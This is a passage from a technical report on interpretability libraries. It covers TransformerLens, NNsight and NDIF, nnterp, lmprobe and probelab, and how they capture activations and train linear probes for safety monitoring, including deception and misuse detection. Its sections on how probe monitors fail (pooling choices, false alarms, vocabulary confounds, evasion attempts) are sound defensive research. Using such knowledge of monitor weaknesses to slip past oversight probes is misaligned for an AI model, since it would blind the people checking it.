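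The bridge also still reimplements attention for many architectures, so that hooks can reach the scores for each pair of tokens. The contributors who added Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 found that this code used Llama's method of encoding positions, which put some logits off by as much as 13.6 until they corrected it. They also found that the bridge's wrappers had been stuck in training mode. In models with non-zero dropout, the reimplemented attention zeroed random entries during ordinary runs, so the same text could give different activations each time. They fixed this in summer 2026. Users of earlier 3.x releases can test for it by running the same text twice and comparing the activations.

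A more general check is to compare the bridge with Transformers directly. The output of `blocks.5.hook_out` should match entry 6 in Transformers' list of hidden states. This check doesn't work for the last layer, because Transformers normally stores that layer's entry after applying the final normalisation. According to notes in the code, TransformerLens uses the plain "eager" version of attention, while Transformers uses a faster one by default. This alone causes differences of about 0.001 in 32-bit arithmetic, and loading both models with eager attention removes them.

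Eager attention uses a lot of memory on long texts because it computes the full table of scores. With 32 heads and 10,000 tokens, the table for one layer has 3.2 billion entries and takes 12.8 GB at 32 bits, the bridge's default precision. Setting `dtype` to a 16-bit format halves the memory for both the table and the weights.

By default, the library adds a beginning-of-sequence token to the text, even for most models that weren't trained with one. The activation at this token is often far larger than at other tokens, so a probe that averages over tokens should usually leave it out. If a chat template has already inserted the token, setting `prepend_bos=False` prevents a second one. Qwen2.5-VL's tokenizer has no such token, so the bridge added the marker that ends a chat turn instead, and the 3-billion-parameter model generated nothing until the developers turned the default off for that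 family.

### How the old defaults changed activations

`HookedTransformer` also altered a model's weights when loading it, which made some analyses simpler without changing the model's predictions. `TransformerBridge` keeps the original weights, so the same text can give different activations in the two versions. The effect on a probe depends on the model's type of normalisation and on where in the model the probe reads activations.

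Each part of a transformer usually normalises the residual stream before reading it. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the method is LayerNorm. For a vector h it computes

ĥ = (h − mean(h)) / sd(h)

and then outputs γ ⊙ ĥ + β. Here mean(h) and sd(h) are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Llama, Mistral and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean and has no β.

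The first change is folding the normalisation's scale γ and shift β (zero in RMSNorm models) into the next linear layer, which computes W(γ ⊙ ĥ + β) + b. The loader can multiply each column of W by the matching entry of γ to get W′, and replace b with b′ = Wβ + b. The layer then computes the same result as W′ĥ + b′, and the normalisation step no longer needs γ and β. Folding leaves the residual stream unchanged but changes the normalisation step's output from γ ⊙ ĥ + β to ĥ. A probe trained on the unfolded output, with weights w and bias c, gives the same scores on the folded output if the researcher replaces w with γ ⊙ w and c with c + w·β.

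The second change, centring, does alter the residual stream. In a LayerNorm model, every part that reads the residual stream first subtracts its mean, so the mean never affects the output. The loader therefore adjusted everything that writes to the residual stream (the embeddings, the output weights of each part, and their biases) so that each contribution had a mean of zero. Their sum then also has a mean of zero, and h becomes

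h′ = h − mean(h)·**1**

where **1** is the vector of all ones. A linear probe's score changes accordingly:

w·h′ = w·h − mean(h) × Σⱼwⱼ

The difference is the activation's mean times the sum of the probe's weights. Because the mean varies from one activation to another, adjusting the bias can't correct for it, and even the ranking of texts can change. Take a probe with w = (1, 0, 1, 0), whose weights sum to 2:

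| Text | Original activation | Mean | Original score | Centred activation | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 7 | (3, −1, 0, −2) | 3 |
| B | (4, −2, 2, −4) | 0 | 6 | (4, −2, 2, −4) | 6 |

Text A ranks above B on the original activations and below it on the centred ones.

Many old probes will still carry over. A difference-of-means probe trained on centred activations is the difference between two vectors whose entries sum to zero, so its weights also sum to zero and the extra term vanishes. The same holds for logistic regression with the squared penalty, because the best weights are a combination of the training activations. Probes generally will not carry over if the researcher rescaled each entry to a common spread before training, as Wu and Wei do. A probe trained on original activations can also fail when run on centred ones.

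Subtracting the average weight from every entry of w fixes an old probe, so that it scores original activations exactly as it used to score centred ones. In the example, w becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the original activations of A and B score 3 and 6.

Nanda writes in *further comments*, the project's explanation of these steps, that he isn't convinced removing the mean is useful. The document does make clear, however, that a LayerNorm model never uses the direction of the residual stream that this removes. A probe trained on the original activations can use it, so it could pick up a pattern that has no influence on what the model does.

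None of this applies to the residual stream of an RMSNorm model. The mean does affect such a model's output, so the old loader skipped centring and only folded γ. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users who fold RMSNorm weights should turn off both the folding of biases and the centring of the folded weights. The default loading steps compare as follows:

| Step | Residual stream | Normalised activations | Models |
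|---|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | No change | Lose γ and β | LayerNorm; RMSNorm (γ only) |
| `center_writing_weights` | Loses each vector's mean | No change | LayerNorm only |
| `fold_value_biases` | No change | No change | Those with value biases; changes values inside attention heads |
| `center_unembed` | No change | No change | Most; shifts all of a token's logits equally |

The new default makes no difference beyond rounding when probing the residual stream of a Llama or Mistral model. It does matter for GPT-2 and Pythia, for probes on normalised activations, and for probes on the values inside attention heads.

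### Compatibility mode

Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading makes the bridge apply the old processing. TransformerLens' migration guide recommends it for analyses that depend on folded or centred weights. Users can switch off individual steps, or pass `no_processing=True` to get the old names without changing the weights.

The mode is useful for reproducing earlier results. For new probes, the original weights are the better choice because they produce the same activations as Transformers, and a probe that will later run in a serving engine has to work on those activations.

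Compatibility mode has also had bugs that the bridge itself did not. Folding isn't safe in some architectures, such as Arcee's AFMoE, which normalises each part's output again before adding it to the residual stream. A tiny AFMoE model with random weights had passed the tests, but on the 6-billion-parameter Trinity-Nano, compatibility mode raised the loss from 2.34 to 10.87. In 2024, Meyer had proposed testing on tiny untrained models and acknowledged that they would be less accurate than the full ones. Compatibility mode also crashed on some GLM models and slightly changed StarCoder2's predictions. The developers' automated checks missed both problems because they skipped the comparison with `HookedTransformer`.

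The contributors fixed these cases in summer 2026, partly by disabling folding where it is unsafe. A user can check any other model by measuring its loss on a few texts with the mode off and then on. Correct processing doesn't change the loss.

### Maintainers and money

TransformerLens has had three main maintainers, or four counting Joseph Bloom, who is named with Nanda as an author of the library and recruited Meyer. Meyer began part time. In his first month, he and about 20 contributors merged around 30 pull requests (proposed code changes), many of which had long gone unanswered. He also adopted semantic versioning, under which only a new major version, such as 3.0, may remove features. Before that, an update within version 1 could break a user's code. By late September 2024, the library had 90 contributors, according to Snyk's *transformer-lens* (2024).

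The redesign depended on donations. In 2025 Meyer asked for $10,000 on Manifund to work on `TransformerBridge` for two months, plus $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. His full goal of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for two months of the work and disclosed that he himself had created the library and that some of his own projects would benefit. Callum McDougall, who used the library to write the ARENA course in AI safety research, also backed the appeal. Meyer later reported that he had released a beta version and had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

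These are small sums for software that hundreds of projects rely on, and one person did much of the work. When Meyer needed to step back, his former colleague Jonah Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson had started contributing in autumn 2025. He released 3.0 about two months after taking over and credits Meyer with much of its design. The handover went well, perhaps because Larson already knew the code. As of September 2026, the front page listed both as maintainers.

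### What 3.0 removed, and what has come back

Larson deprecated `HookedTransformer` in 3.0. It will keep working throughout version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it. In April, however, Larson wrote that the team intended to remove it but had not made the decision official. He may remove the aliases for old hook names at the same time. New projects should use the bridge and its new names.

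The first release of the bridge lacked four loading options that `HookedTransformer` had. By June 2026 the developers had restored two of them: `n_devices`, which splits a model across several GPUs, and `n_ctx`, which sets the maximum text length. The migration guide still listed both as removed, so the code is more reliable than the documentation on this point. The bridge had also gained `device_map`, Hugging Face's own way of distributing a model. That summer the developers added a test suite for loading on several GPUs and fixed bugs it revealed.

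The June code still lacked `move_to_device` and `first_n_layers`. The lack of `first_n_layers` matters for probing because a probe on layer 16 of a 32-layer model doesn't need the later layers, and loading only the first half would save nearly half the memory. Users can still stop a run after a chosen layer, which saves time, but the later layers' weights still take up memory.

Version 3.1.0 was out by May 2026, and development continued through the summer. Some of the work was needed to keep the library compatible with Hugging Face Transformers. Before the release of 3.0, contributors adapted it to Transformers 5, which stores some model settings differently, and they later corrected layer names for Transformers 5.13. The bridge has made adding models much easier, but its adapters still need such repairs.

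TransformerLens still leaves probe training to the user. Its front page in September 2026 described loading models, caching activations and editing them, but didn't mention fitting classifiers. The developers had recently added JacobianLens, which helps interpret activations from earlier layers in terms of the model's output but doesn't learn from labelled texts. To train a probe, a researcher passes `X` and the labels to scikit-learn or another library, and has to write code to split the data, choose a layer and save the result.

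## NNsight and nnterp: capture from unmodified and remote models

NNsight has always run a model's original code and attached to it from outside, as TransformerLens began to do in version 3. It keeps the original name of each part of the model, and these names vary between architectures. nnterp, a small library built on NNsight, adds names that are the same across architectures. The team at Northeastern University that develops NNsight also runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that executes the same NNsight code on models too large for most researchers' own machines.

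### How a trace runs

To use NNsight, a researcher writes ordinary Python inside a block known as a trace. With version 0.8.4, which came out on 23 November 2026, this code captures the same layer of GPT-2 as the TransformerLens example:

```python
import torch
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

rows = []
for text in texts:
    with model.trace(text):
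        h = model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1].save()
    rows.append(h[0].detach().cpu())
X = torch.stack(rows)
```

The line inside the trace uses the layer's output as if it already existed, although the model hasn't run yet. NDIF's *nnsight*, the guide to version 0.6.2 from earlier in 2026, explains how this works:

1. When Python reaches the `with` line, NNsight copies the source code of the block and skips the block itself.
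2. NNsight runs the copied code in a separate thread alongside the model.
3. When the code needs a layer's `.output`, its thread pauses.
4. The model reaches that layer, and a PyTorch hook passes the output to the waiting thread.
5. The thread reads or changes the output and continues until it needs another value. The model then carries on, using the changed output if there is one.

Values disappear at the end of the block unless the code calls `.save()` on them. The guide to version 0.8.4, also titled NDIF's *nnsight*, describes the same interleaving of the user's code with the model's run. The first versions instead recorded the user's operations in a graph and executed it later. In current versions the code handles real tensors, so ordinary `if` statements and loops work inside a trace.

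The code has to read layers in the order the model computes them. If it reads layer 5 and then layer 2, NNsight raises an error because layer 2 has already run and its output is gone.

Researchers looking for deception often want activations from the model's own answer rather than from the prompt. NNsight can capture these while the model writes:

```python
with model.generate(prompt, max_new_tokens=50) as tracer:
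    acts = nnsight.save([])
    for step in tracer.iter[:50]:
        acts.append(model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1])
```

The first entry in `acts` belongs to the last token of the prompt, and each later entry belongs to a token of the answer. The answer's final token has no entry, because the model stops before processing it.

### Running the same code on NDIF

With a free NDIF key, a researcher can run a trace on a hosted model by adding one argument:

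```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B")
with model.trace(text, remote=True):
    h = model.model.layers[39].output[:, -1].save()
```

Without `dispatch=True`, the researcher's computer doesn't load the weights. NNsight sends the code to NDIF, which runs it and returns the saved values. NDIF's *The Fabric* recommends developing a method on a small local model and then running it on a large remote one. Many users share each loaded model, and a job may take only a fraction of a second.

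The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, so its weights take up 810 GB at 16 bits and would need at least eleven 80 GB GPUs. NDIF users don't need this hardware, but they still have to download the captured activations. At the model's width of 16,384, saving one vector per text from a single layer takes 328 MB for 10,000 texts. Saving a vector for every token would take 164 GB if each text had 500 tokens. Pooling inside the trace, as `[:, -1]` does here, reduces the download because only the pooled vector leaves the server. Since version 0.3.0, users have also been able to run whole training loops on the server.

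The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF through a grant. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern, directs it, and the computing capacity comes from Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. According to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, as it stood in June 2026, the service used one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. It listed four models:

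| Model | Parameters | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Warm |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Warm |

"Hot" presumably means that a model is already on the GPUs, and "warm" that NDIF can load it quickly. Some such arrangement is necessary because the eight H200s have about 1.1 TB of memory in total, and the two largest models together need roughly 1.5 TB at the precision their developers released them in.

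All four models date from 2024 or January 2025, which is old for safety work on current systems. Researchers can also ask for other models. In autumn 2025, NDIF (2025) recruited testers for a system that loads models on demand and is meant to eventually cover any model on Hugging Face. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises on-demand loading of models, including checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), and gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B as an example.

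Researchers who rely on the service can use only the models NDIF keeps loaded, and their jobs may have to queue. Their texts leave their own computers, which may rule the service out for confidential prompts or unpublished test sets. The service's grant funding could also end. NDIF offers the publicly funded computing to research and educational users with a US affiliation or collaborator, but its sign-up page, NDIF's *NNsight*, calls all the models "open for public use". Researchers outside the United States would therefore need to confirm that they have access before planning a project around the service.

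The risk of depending on NDIF is fairly small, however, because NNsight can run anywhere without it. The server code, NDIF's *National Deep Inference Fabric* (2023), is also public under the permissive MIT licence, so a university with enough GPUs could run its own copy. Researchers who may want to repeat an experiment elsewhere should record the exact model revision and the versions of NNsight and Transformers.

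### nnterp and the trouble with tuples

Inconsistent layer names are a nuisance, but code that uses the wrong name at least stops with an error. Inconsistent return types are a worse problem, since some layers return activations as a plain tensor and others in a tuple. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that Llama and Qwen layers switched from tuples to tensors in Transformers 4.54 and that this "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments".

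Take a text of ten tokens and a model with a width of 4,096. Code written for tuples begins with `output[0]` to get the activations out. If the layer returns a tensor, `output[0]` instead selects the first text in the batch, and everything after it applies to the wrong dimension:

| Code | Result if the layer returns a tuple | Result if it returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0][:, -1]` | The last token's activation (4,096 numbers) | The last entry of each token's activation (10 numbers) |
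| `output[0].mean(dim=1)` | The average over tokens (4,096 numbers) | The average of each token's own entries (10 numbers) |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | The last token's activation (4,096 numbers) | An error |

Writing out all three dimensions, as in the last row, is an easy safeguard. With the other two versions, a researcher whose texts all have the same length could train a probe on the ten numbers and get no warning.

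Clément Dumas, a researcher at the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay, wrote nnterp to deal with both problems. When it loads a model, it uses a feature of NNsight to give the parts new names close to Llama's. The list of layers becomes `layers` in every architecture, although the original names continue to work. The library also provides `layers_output`, which always returns a tensor:

```python
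from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")
with model.trace(text):
    h = model.layers_output[5][:, -1].save()
```

The researcher can switch to a supported Llama or Gemma model by changing only the model's name. nnterp has similar shortcuts for the attention part of a layer and for the part that works on each token separately, but not yet for the values inside attention heads.

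### What nnterp tests

nnterp runs quick tests each time it loads a model. They check that it found the layers and other main parts, and that the layers' outputs have the expected shape. They also check that changing an activation changes the model's output. If the user has requested attention probabilities, the tests confirm that these add up to one. Dumas writes that the tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the day of its release.

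The same tests ship with the package, and a researcher can run them on a particular model or on a whole architecture:

```
python -m nnterp run_tests --class-names "LlamaForCausalLM"
```

When given an architecture's name, as here, the command tests a toy model, which is quick and takes little compute, but the `--model-names` option makes it test the real model. NDIF's *Model Validation & Testing* recommends running the command before research on a new architecture. nnterp also warns users if nobody has run the tests with their installed versions of NNsight and Transformers.

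These are sanity checks. A shape test would pass even if nnterp had picked the wrong part of the model, as long as the output had the right dimensions. Tests on toy models can also miss faults that appear only in full-sized ones, as TransformerLens' developers found with Trinity-Nano.

The latest version of the paper, which Dumas posted on 14 December 2025, gives inconsistent figures for coverage. The abstract gives more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families, a later section gives 21 families, and an appendix lists 26 model classes that passed the tests. Some families have more than one class, which explains part of the discrepancy. Access to attention probabilities was unfinished for four of the 26 classes, including the one for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but this doesn't affect probes on the residual stream. By any of these counts, nnterp covers far fewer architectures than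 the 140 or more that TransformerLens had in September 2026. For an unlisted architecture, users can supply the names themselves in a few lines of code or use plain NNsight.

Dumas doesn't report measuring how closely nnterp's activations match those of the Hugging Face originals. There is good reason to expect a match, because nnterp runs Hugging Face's own code, so there is no second implementation that could differ. The case is stronger than for TransformerLens, whose bridge still reimplements attention for many architectures. But the project's own descriptions of compatibility conflict. Dumas promises "perfect compatibility" on the *nnterp* package page, whereas NDIF's page on testing lists it among the things that nnterp can't guarantee, because renaming might cause trouble in rare cases.

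Researchers can check their own model the same way as with TransformerLens, by comparing `layers_output[5]` with entry 6 in Transformers' list of hidden states. Setting `enable_attention_probs=True` makes nnterp use eager attention, which can cause small differences here too.

### baukit and pyvene

For many probing projects NNsight is more than the job requires. baukit, a small library that Bau wrote before NDIF existed, wraps a PyTorch hook in a convenient form:

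```python
from baukit import Trace

with Trace(model, "transformer.h.5") as t:
    model(**tokens)
h = t.output
```

`Trace` attaches the hook at the start of the block and removes it at the end, so a forgotten hook can't interfere with later runs. `TraceDict` does the same for several layers. Unlike in NNsight, the code in the block runs normally, which makes mistakes easier to find. The user has to know the layer's name and whether it returns a tuple. Bau's group now puts its effort into NNsight, and baukit is unlikely to gain many new features. But it depends on little besides PyTorch's hooks, so it needs little maintenance, and a researcher could replace it with the few lines of hook code shown at the start of this report.

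pyvene, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford presented in 2024, has the user describe an experiment in a configuration instead of writing code that runs inside the model. Each entry names a layer, a component such as the layer's output, and an intervention, meaning something to do with the activation there. One type of intervention simply collects activations, which is all that a probe needs. Others replace activations with those from another text or learn a change through training. Dumas describes it as a framework for causal interventions, and that is where it is most useful. A configuration is easy to save and share, so other researchers can apply exactly the same changes. For capture alone it adds concepts to learn without much benefit over a hook. pyvene's short component names rely on a table of known architectures, so a model newer than the installed release may require the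 full path to each part.

### Changes to the interface, and debugging

NNsight's version number is still below 1.0, and its interface has changed several times. NDIF's *Changelog* (2024) and NDIF's *Releases* (2026) record some of the changes, and the guides to versions 0.6.2 and 0.8.4 reveal others:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.0 | 29 August 2024 | `.inputs` replaces `.input` for all of a module's inputs; `.input` now returns only the first |
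| 0.5.8 | 10 October 2025 | `tracer.result` returns the full result of generation |
| 0.5.13 | 19 December 2025 | Rewritten support for vLLM; optional settings that speed up traces |
| 0.5.14 | 8 January 2026 | A connection setting for NDIF disappears, and the server address must include `https://` |
| 0.8.4 | 23 November 2026 | Examples load models with `TransformersModel`; those for 0.6.2 used `LanguageModel` |

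The change to `.input` can spoil results without raising an error. Before version 0.3.0, `layer.input[0][0]` returned the activations of every token, but it now returns only the activation of the first token of the first text. In a Llama model, that token is the same beginning-of-sequence marker for every text, so a probe would receive identical inputs and could do no better than chance.

The examples also differ in how they read a GPT-2 layer, using `output[0]` for 0.6.2 and `output` for 0.8.4. This probably reflects a change in Transformers, since `.output` returns whatever the layer returns. Old NNsight scripts can therefore fail in the way the table of tuples shows, even if NNsight itself hasn't changed. Printing the shape of a captured activation is a sensible first step after any upgrade or a move from a local model to NDIF, whose servers may have a different version of Transformers.

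nnterp protects users from some of this but has its own versions to keep in step. The repository has moved from Dumas's personal account to the NDIF team's, where a software index lists it as NDIF's *nnterp* (2024), with 11 open issues in January 2026. Version 1.3.0 was still the latest in late October 2026. That was before NNsight 0.8.4 came out, so anyone combining the two should run nnterp's tests first. Dumas also contributes to NNsight, including a fix to its vLLM support in version 0.5.14.

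Debugging a trace takes some getting used to, because the code doesn't run where the user wrote it. If the user forgets `.save()`, the problem appears only after the block ends, when the value is gone. An unbounded loop over `tracer.iter[:]` waits forever for another generation step, so the code after it in the same block never runs. The user may notice only when Python reports that a variable doesn't exist. nnterp's developers also ran into an error where NNsight couldn't find a trace's source code. They worked around it by deleting Python's cached files, and expected newer versions of NNsight to have fixed it. Dumas asks anyone who finds a bug in nnterp to try reproducing it in plain NNsight first, since the cause may be there.

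NDIF responded to these difficulties in version 0.5.14 mainly with documentation. It added a table of common errors, a warning about unlimited loops and two long guides, one of them about 1,800 lines of instructions for AI coding agents. It also added tests of how NNsight reports errors. To save time, the same release limited automatic testing to two files. The new tests for debugging and remote execution are in other files, so developers had to run them by hand at that point.

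## lmprobe and probelab: libraries for training probes

TransformerLens, NNsight and nnterp give the user activations but don't train a classifier on them. Two small libraries, lmprobe and probelab, do. In lmprobe, one Python object handles every step from the input texts to a saved probe. probelab, which Alex Serrano develops in the GitHub repository serteal/probelab, accepts activations from any capture tool and focuses on training and evaluating probes. lmprobe is the quicker way to get a first result, but probelab fits better if a project already has capture code or needs probes that read every token.

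### From texts to a saved probe in lmprobe

This code trains a probe on two lists of texts and saves it:

```python
from lmprobe import Probe

probe = Probe(
    layers=16,
    model="meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct",
    classifier="logistic_regression",
    pooling="last_token",
)
probe.fit(harmful_texts, harmless_texts)
probabilities = probe.predict_proba(new_texts)
probe.save("harmful.pkl")
```

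Calling `fit` runs the model, captures the last token's activation at layer 16 (counting from zero) and fits a logistic regression. The method names follow scikit-learn, and `classifier` accepts any scikit-learn classifier. lmprobe runs the model with Transformers by default, but changing two settings makes NNsight send the job to NDIF instead. This requires "US-based access", according to lmprobe's *HuggingFace Activation Datasets*.

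The steps also work separately. The `fit_from_activations` method accepts the table `X` from the earlier TransformerLens and NNsight examples, so lmprobe can train on activations from other tools as long as each text has one vector.

The developer wrote lmprobe mainly to detect people who misuse chatbots, for example to plan cyberattacks, and less to detect deceptive models. According to the documentation's front page, a linear probe "provably reflects what the model represents". This claim is too strong, because a probe may detect little more than vocabulary, and lmprobe includes baselines to check for this. The latest release on the Python package index, 0.10.3, dates from 22 April 2026 and has an MIT licence.

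### Choosing layers

If the user doesn't set `layers`, lmprobe uses the middle third of the model, which is layers 10 to 21 in a 32-layer model. It joins their activations end to end, so at a width of 4,096 the probe has 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 inputs. lmprobe's *003* (2026), a design note drafted by Claude, argues that a single classifier on the joined activations can pick up patterns that span several layers. It also warns that using all 32 layers gives 131,072 inputs and makes regularisation necessary. With a few hundred training texts, a single layer is a safer starting point than the default.

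When lmprobe combines layers, it first rescales each entry to a common spread. Activations usually grow with depth, and larger values need smaller weights for the same effect, so without rescaling the penalty on weights would favour later layers.

The library can also search for good layers. A sweep trains a separate probe on each layer and compares them. The `fast_auto` option fits one probe to all layers, ranks the layers by the size of their weights, and refits on the best few. The `auto` option uses Group Lasso, which selects layers during training. With logistic loss, and with w_ℓ for the weights on layer ℓ, Group Lasso minimises

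(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + α Σ_ℓ ‖w_ℓ‖

The penalty can remove whole layers because its norm isn't squared. The pull of a squared penalty fades as weights approach zero, so it shrinks them without eliminating them. The unsquared norm always pulls towards zero with strength α. If fitting the data pulls a layer's weights away from zero more weakly than that, all of them become exactly zero. Neighbouring layers hold similar information because each adds to the same running sum, so which of two neighbours the penalty keeps may be close to arbitrary.

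lmprobe's *Layer Selection & Sweep* describes Group Lasso as slower but more principled than `fast_auto`, without measurements of either. It recommends a sweep when the researcher knows nothing about the task in advance. Its example, however, passes the test texts to `best_layer`, which picks the layer with the highest score on them. Users should pass `best_layer` a separate validation set instead.

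### Why the average and the maximum disagree

lmprobe can pool before the probe or after it. With the prefix `activation:`, it reduces the activations to one vector and scores that. With `score:`, it scores every token and then reduces the scores. A bare `mean` stands for `activation:mean` and a bare `max` for `score:max`. Asking for `activation:max` does something different again. According to lmprobe's *Pooling*, it takes the maximum of each entry separately, so the resulting vector can mix entries from many tokens and match none of them.

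The choice matters most for long texts. Suppose a probe flags any text with a score above zero. A harmful request has 20 tokens, each scoring 3, and tokens of ordinary code score −1. A harmless file contains one odd token, perhaps a variable called `exploit`, that scores 3.5.

| Text | Average score | Maximum score | Highest average over 10 tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone (20 tokens) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
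| The request with 1,980 tokens of code | −0.96 | 3 | 3 |
| 2,000 tokens of harmless code, one odd token | −1.00 | 3.5 | −0.55 |

Averaging the scores over the whole text misses the request once there is enough code around it. Taking the maximum catches the request but also flags the harmless file. Averaging over a short window classifies all three cases correctly, because one odd token can't outweigh the other nine in the window.

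Using the maximum token score causes more false alarms as texts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, a text of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a text of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. A threshold chosen on short texts is therefore unreliable on long ones.

lmprobe has no built-in option for windows, but setting `inference_pooling="all"` returns a probability for every token, and a user can compute the rest for texts of ten tokens or more:

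```python
p = probe.predict_proba([text])[0]
score = np.convolve(p, np.ones(10) / 10, mode="valid").max()
```

lmprobe's documentation suggests training on the last token and then scoring every token in this way for live monitoring. This has a risk, since the probe has seen only last tokens in training and may give odd scores elsewhere.

lmprobe's `score:mean` averages a linear probe's probabilities across tokens. This can give a different classification from averaging the raw scores, which is equivalent to scoring the average activation. For example, if three tokens score 8, −2 and −2, the average score is 1.33, which converts to a probability of 0.79. The tokens' separate probabilities are 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41. At a threshold of 0.5, the two methods give opposite classifications.

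### Caching and shared activations

lmprobe saves every activation it captures, so a second run on the same texts skips the model. Users can halve the disk space by storing 16-bit numbers, set a size limit, or keep the cache in Amazon's S3 cloud storage. The size limit isn't enforced on every write, so the user has to call `evict()` now and then to delete the least recently used entries.

lmprobe's *Caching* describes the key to each cache entry as a hash of the text and the model's name, which would leave out the model's revision and the version of Transformers. If either changes, the cache may return activations from the old setup without warning. Users can avoid this by giving each project its own cache folder and starting a new one after an upgrade.

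Researchers can also publish captured activations on Hugging Face so others can train probes without a GPU. By default, the caching tool pools activations before saving them, so anyone who wants to compare last-token and mean probes has to set `cache_pooled=False` before the first run.

The shared format has an index and separate data files for each layer. lmprobe's specification gives the example of 7,660 texts run through a model with 126 layers and a width of 16,384. A researcher who needs only the last-token activations from one layer would download 0.5 GB, while the activations for the remaining tokens at that layer take up 36 GB. The index also records the exact model revision and the versions of PyTorch and Transformers, which the local cache key lacks. It describes the layout fully enough that someone could read the data without lmprobe, so a published dataset should remain usable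 even if the library doesn't. But testing a probe on texts outside the dataset, such as new attempts to evade the probe, still requires running the model.

### Baselines, and an example that needs them

lmprobe's most useful feature for safety research may be its set of baselines, which one object called `BaselineBattery` runs together. lmprobe's *Baselines* explains how to interpret a tie between a probe and most of them:

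| Baseline | What it uses | Likely meaning if the probe does no better |
|---|---|---|
| `bow`, `tfidf` | Word counts | The probe relies on vocabulary |
| `sentence_length` | Length only | The two groups differ in length |
| `sentence_transformers` | Embeddings from a separate model | The signal is general meaning, not specific to this model |
| `layer_0` | The earliest activations | The signal is which tokens appear and where |
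| `random_direction` | One random direction | Almost any direction works |

Other baselines guess at random, always choose the more common label, use the main directions of variation in the activations, or use how predictable the text is to the model.

Two of the baselines test less than their names suggest. `random_direction` uses a single direction, but in Anthropic's test the best of many random directions came close to the actual probe, so running it with many seeds would be a fairer comparison. `shuffled_labels` trains on labels in random order, but the documentation lists it as a text-only method, so it doesn't retrain the probe. To find out how easily the probe memorises, a user has to refit it on shuffled labels and check its training accuracy, or measure selectivity with a control task.

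lmprobe's *Tutorial* shows why such checks matter. It trains probes on true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, using shared activations from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 24 layers. On statements about which country a city is in, logistic regression at layer 9 was 95.6% accurate, while the plain difference of means reached only about 70%. The tutorial chose layer 9 using the same 298 test statements, though with a gap this large the main finding would survive a cleaner split.

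The tutorial concludes that the difference of means isn't the best direction for this model. lmprobe's `lda` (linear discriminant analysis) option is essentially Marks and Tegmark's corrected version of the difference of means. But it has to estimate how 896 entries vary together, and 1,188 training statements are barely enough for that.

The probe was 100% accurate at layer 0 on statements such as "Fifty-six is smaller than eighty-one". The tutorial takes this as a sign that the model represents numerical order very strongly, which may be right, but the result isn't evidence that the probe detects truth. If every statement has the form "A is smaller than B", a score that rises with B and falls with A is enough to classify them. Running the same probe on "larger than" statements would test this, because it would still work if it detected truth but would get nearly every answer wrong if it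 tracked only the order of the numbers.

The result also casts doubt on the documentation's description of the `layer_0` baseline as "input embeddings only". These statements all end in a full stop, which always has the same embedding, so a last-token probe on embeddings could do no better than chance. Layer 0 must therefore be the output of the first layer, after one round of attention, which is also how the design note defines it.

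### probelab: labelled dimensions, masks and metrics

probelab starts where capture ends. The user wraps an array of activations and names its dimensions:

```python
import probelab as pl

train = pl.Activations(train_array, dims="bsh")
test = pl.Activations(test_array, dims="bsh")

probe = pl.probes.Logistic().fit(train.mean("s"), train_labels)
scores = probe.predict(test.mean("s"))

pl.metrics.auroc(test_labels, scores)
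pl.metrics.recall_at_fpr(test_labels, scores, fpr=0.01)
```

The letters stand for batch (the texts), sequence (the tokens) and hidden size (the width). Writing `mean("s")` averages over tokens wherever that dimension is in the array. Naming the dimensions reduces the risk of the silent mix-ups that nnterp guards against, but the user still has to label them correctly. If the user swaps two letters, the code will average over the wrong dimension.

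The arrays can come from Transformers, TransformerLens, NNsight, nnterp, vLLM-Lens, plain hooks or saved files. probelab also has an optional capture function, which relies on the mirin library. The function lets users choose tokens with a mask, a list that marks which tokens to include. For example, `pl.masks.assistant()` keeps only the model's answers.

Masks matter because chat prompts contain a lot of text unrelated to the label. Suppose each conversation starts with the same 400-token system prompt, followed by 150 tokens that differ. The system prompt produces the same activations every time, because a token can attend only to earlier ones. Averaging over all 550 tokens therefore shrinks the differences between conversations to 27% of their size. Masking out the system prompt prevents this, provided that the live system applies the same mask.

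The last line of the code measures recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is meaningful only with many negative examples. The test set in probelab's sample code has 32 made-up texts, 16 of them negative. One percent of 16 is less than one text, so the function would in effect report recall with no false positives. Even 1,000 negatives give only a rough figure, since ten false positives among them are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The function also picks its threshold using the data it receives. A deployed probe's threshold must be set in advance, so its false positive rate may differ from 1%.

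### Attention probes

Besides logistic regression, probelab offers probes that take every token's activation and learn which tokens matter. The best known is the attention probe. For a text with activations h₁, …, hₙ, it computes

f = Σₖ Σⱼ aₖⱼ (vₖ·hⱼ)

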